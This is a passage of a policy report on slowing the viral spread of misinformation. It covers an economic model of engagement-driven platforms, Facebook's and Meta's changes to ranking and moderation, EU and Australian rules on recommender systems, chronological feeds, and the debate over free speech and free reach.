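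Entertainment would probably lose the most views under any rule based on speed or popularity, since so much of what spreads quickly is jokes, sport and music. Each viewer would lose little, but people who earn a living from their videos could lose more. The effect of a review delay on their income is unknown.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how damping affects local emergency posts. Researchers would need to collect true warnings from past fires and floods, estimate how many nearby people each would have reached in its first hour with and without damping, and count the warnings that reviewers held by mistake. None of the experiments described here did this. Platform-wide averages would hide the problem, because they barely change when an evacuation notice fails to reach 500 people.

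### What an engagement-maximising platform would do

Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius (2024) explain the commercial incentive in *A Model of Online Misinformation*. In the model, people see an article that may be false and decide whether to share it. They enjoy the approval sharing brings but dislike being called out for spreading misinformation. The platform tries to maximize engagement and controls whether an article circulates among like-minded people or a mixed audience.

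A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose that sharing is worth 1 to a user and being called out costs 4. If an article is false, somebody calls the user out 90% of the time in a mixed audience but only 30% of the time among like-minded people. The expected cost of sharing is

chance the article is false × chance of being called out if it is × 4

| Article | Cost in a mixed audience | Cost among like-minded people |
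|---|---|---|
| Reliable (5% chance of being false) | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Unreliable (40% chance of being false) | 1.44 | 0.48 |

People share an article when the cost of sharing it is below 1. They will share the reliable article with anyone, so the platform does best by showing it to the larger, mixed audience. They will share the unreliable article only among like-minded people, so the platform shows it to them. If the mixed audience is 10,000 people and the like-minded one is 3,000, the unreliable article gets 3,000 views instead of the none it would get from the mixed audience.

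Acemoglu and colleagues find that this incentive is strongest when content is likely to be false, people are more polarised, and the content is more divisive. The platform in their model spreads misinformation to get engagement it would otherwise lose, not to mislead people.

The most helpful rules change who sees an article or what users know about it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting how far an algorithm may separate users by ideology and requiring disclosure of an article's source. In the example, a rule that required a mixed audience would stop people from sharing the unreliable article. A cap of 2,000 views would reduce the harm by a third, but the platform would still choose the like-minded audience.

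Removing only some false articles can backfire. Suppose a platform has 100 unreliable articles, 40 of them false, and removes half of the false ones. If users know this, they will think each remaining article has a 25% chance of being false (20 ÷ 80). The expected penalty for sharing with a mixed audience falls to 0.25 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, so users start sharing these articles widely. Views of false articles rise from 120,000 (40 × 3,000) to 200,000 (20 × 10,000). Partial damping could have a similar effect if users took normal reach as a sign that somebody had checked a post.

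The model simplifies the platform's interests, since real companies also care about advertisers, regulators and whether people return next year, all of which can favour damping. The toxicity experiment suggests another reason why a company might do too little damping. Some of the time that users stopped spending on Facebook went to its competitors, which gained from the change without sharing the loss.

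### Facebook's adoption and retreat

In 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for their expected onward spread. Its staff then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to an internal memo reported by The Wall Street Journal, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to extend it if that substantially reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase.

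*Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) traces how Facebook's treatment of news changed between 2017 and 2022. The study uses a regression on 130,448 widely shared links in the United States to predict a link's views from its shares, its clicks, its source's NewsGuard score and how partisan its audience was. The average link had about 15.3 million views. With the other factors held constant, a link whose audience was one standard deviation more partisan had about 2.3 million fewer views. Each extra NewsGuard point was associated with about 28,800 more views, so a link from a source rated 90 would get about 860,000 more than one from a source rated 60.

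These relationships changed from quarter to quarter. Each share was associated with 70.8 views in late 2017 but 45.6 in the third quarter of 2020, a fall of about 36%. The penalty for partisan audiences reached 2.9 million views in that quarter. The advantage for well-rated sources rose from about 31,500 views per point in spring 2020 to 76,900 a year later. Giglietto and Marino argue that such sudden changes point to decisions by Facebook, because the structure of people's networks changes slowly.

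That is plausible, but the timing doesn't closely match the emergency measures around the 2020 election, which Giglietto and Marino emphasise. The partisan penalty was largest in the quarter before the election, and the advantage for well-rated sources was largest after Facebook withdrew the measures in March 2021. Other ranking changes may explain the mismatch, as Facebook began testing a reduction in political content in February 2021. The mix of news also changed quickly during the pandemic, and a regression can't fully separate this effect from changes in ranking.

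In January 2025 Meta announced a broad retreat from its earlier moderation policies in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, a statement by Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs. The company said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and use Community Notes instead. It also said it would stop reducing the reach of political content, a practice it had followed since 2021. Meta later confirmed that a note would not reduce a post's distribution.

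Platformer reported that month that the retreat went further than the statement suggested, and that Meta had told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States, including posts that its own software identified as likely hoaxes. Platformer wrote that these systems had been able to cut the reach of such posts by more than 90%. That figure applies only to posts the systems caught, so it doesn't show how much total exposure to misinformation rose after Meta switched them off.

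Meta's June 2026 description of its feed still lists fact-checkers' ratings as a signal, and the 2025 announcement covered only the United States. Meta's WhatsApp has kept its forwarding limits. They may be easier to keep because WhatsApp doesn't put advertisements in private chats and doesn't have to judge whether messages are true. The measures that Meta dropped required it to judge truth, which exposed the company to political attack.

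### European and Australian law

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring damping. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including those to elections, public health and freedom of expression, and take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them. The law lists changes to recommender systems among the possible steps but doesn't prescribe a formula, so a platform could comply with a circuit breaker, more fact-checking or another measure.

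The Act also has a crisis procedure for serious threats to public security or public health. The European Commission can require large platforms to assess how they contribute to the threat and to act, normally for up to three months. The platforms choose the measures. This could produce something like Facebook's 2020 emergency changes, but with a legal trigger, an end date and reports to a regulator.

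In January 2026, the European Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks from its recommendations, including its switch to a system based on Grok. In February, it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the law. Neither step ordered a platform to slow unsupported claims.

Australia has focused on giving users a choice of feed. The draft law that Albanese and Wells announced in *My feed, My Way* on September 8, 2026 would make platforms ask new and existing users whether their default feed should have personalised recommendations or come from the accounts they follow. Parliament passed the wider bill on November 25, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default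 social feed in users’ hands* (2026), a 12-month transition follows, and the minister can specify by rule which services must offer the choice. The maximum penalty for breaching the law's duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The Australian law covers a narrower set of harms than the European one. In a commentary on the draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) doubts that the law would extend in practice to risks to democracy or elections. In August 2026, Meta agreed to give teenagers a similar choice, the option of a non-personalised feed, as part of a settlement with US states, according to *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* (Bradbury, 2026).

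### Why a chronological default isn't damping

News coverage often describes the Australian alternative as chronological. The Nightly's *Social media laws* says users could choose to see posts from followed accounts in chronological order, but in its announcement the government promised only that the posts would come from those accounts. As GeekRadar points out, this leaves the order open. A platform might still be able to rank these posts by engagement.

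A strictly chronological feed differs from damping because it doesn't respond to how fast a post is growing or how much evidence supports it. If 12 followed accounts reshare a rumour, the rumour can appear 12 times. The feed also rules out any damping that works by lowering a post's ranking score, because it has no such score. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, though the emergency measures probably exaggerated the difference.

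A chronological feed removes recommendations from strangers, which could slow some cascades. Suppose 100 people see each share, 40 of them through recommendations, and a quarter of users switch to a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Views per share would fall from 100 to 90. In the worked example with an R of 1.5, that would cut a post's total from 17,100 views to 6,700. A true post with the same R would lose just as many views. The real effect would be smaller if reshares from followed accounts filled the space left by recommendations.

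A quarter may also be too high, since Cunningham and colleagues found that people seldom use ranking controls. A notification that makes everyone choose should have more effect than a setting hidden in a menu, and a large natural test in Australia may soon show how much more.

### Free speech and free reach

Opponents of these rules argue that controlling reach means controlling speech. Henderson, Taylor and Canavan argue in *Coalition opposes Labor’s Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form* that the Australian draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech, news and political debate. Smalley reports that the US government also criticised the plan and was particularly concerned about "forced chronological feeds". Albanese answered that Australians would now decide what they see, "rather than someone in the United States".

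That answer works for a choice of feed, but damping applies whether or not the reader has asked for it. Its defenders usually reply that authors can still publish, followers can still visit their pages, and nobody has a right to a recommendation. The researcher Renée DiResta summed up this argument in the title of a 2018 Wired article, *Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach*. Every ranking system already gives some posts less reach than others, usually because they draw less engagement.

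The reply is convincing for a rule that only withdraws an extra push, such as a bonus for posts likely to be reshared. It is weaker for a severe demotion, because most people never visit an author's page and a post missing from feeds is nearly invisible. Who makes the rule also matters. A company that damps posts on its own initiative makes an editorial choice, while a government that tells it which claims lack evidence could suppress criticism of itself. Official sources have been wrong in emergencies, so their denial shouldn't be enough to hold a post back indefinitely.

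American law makes it difficult for the government to mandate damping. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them can be protected expression. The majority left open how this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Platforms would probably challenge a US law requiring damping, whether or not users objected to it.

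Rules that ignore a post's viewpoint reduce the danger of political abuse, since a forwarding limit of five, for example, applies equally to a government minister and a critic. A rule that depends on evidence has to judge claims, so it needs more protection against error: a published standard, a time limit, notice to the author and a way to appeal. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give authors reasons when they demote a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a general ranking formula that lowers thousands of posts at once, so their authors may never learn why so few people saw them.
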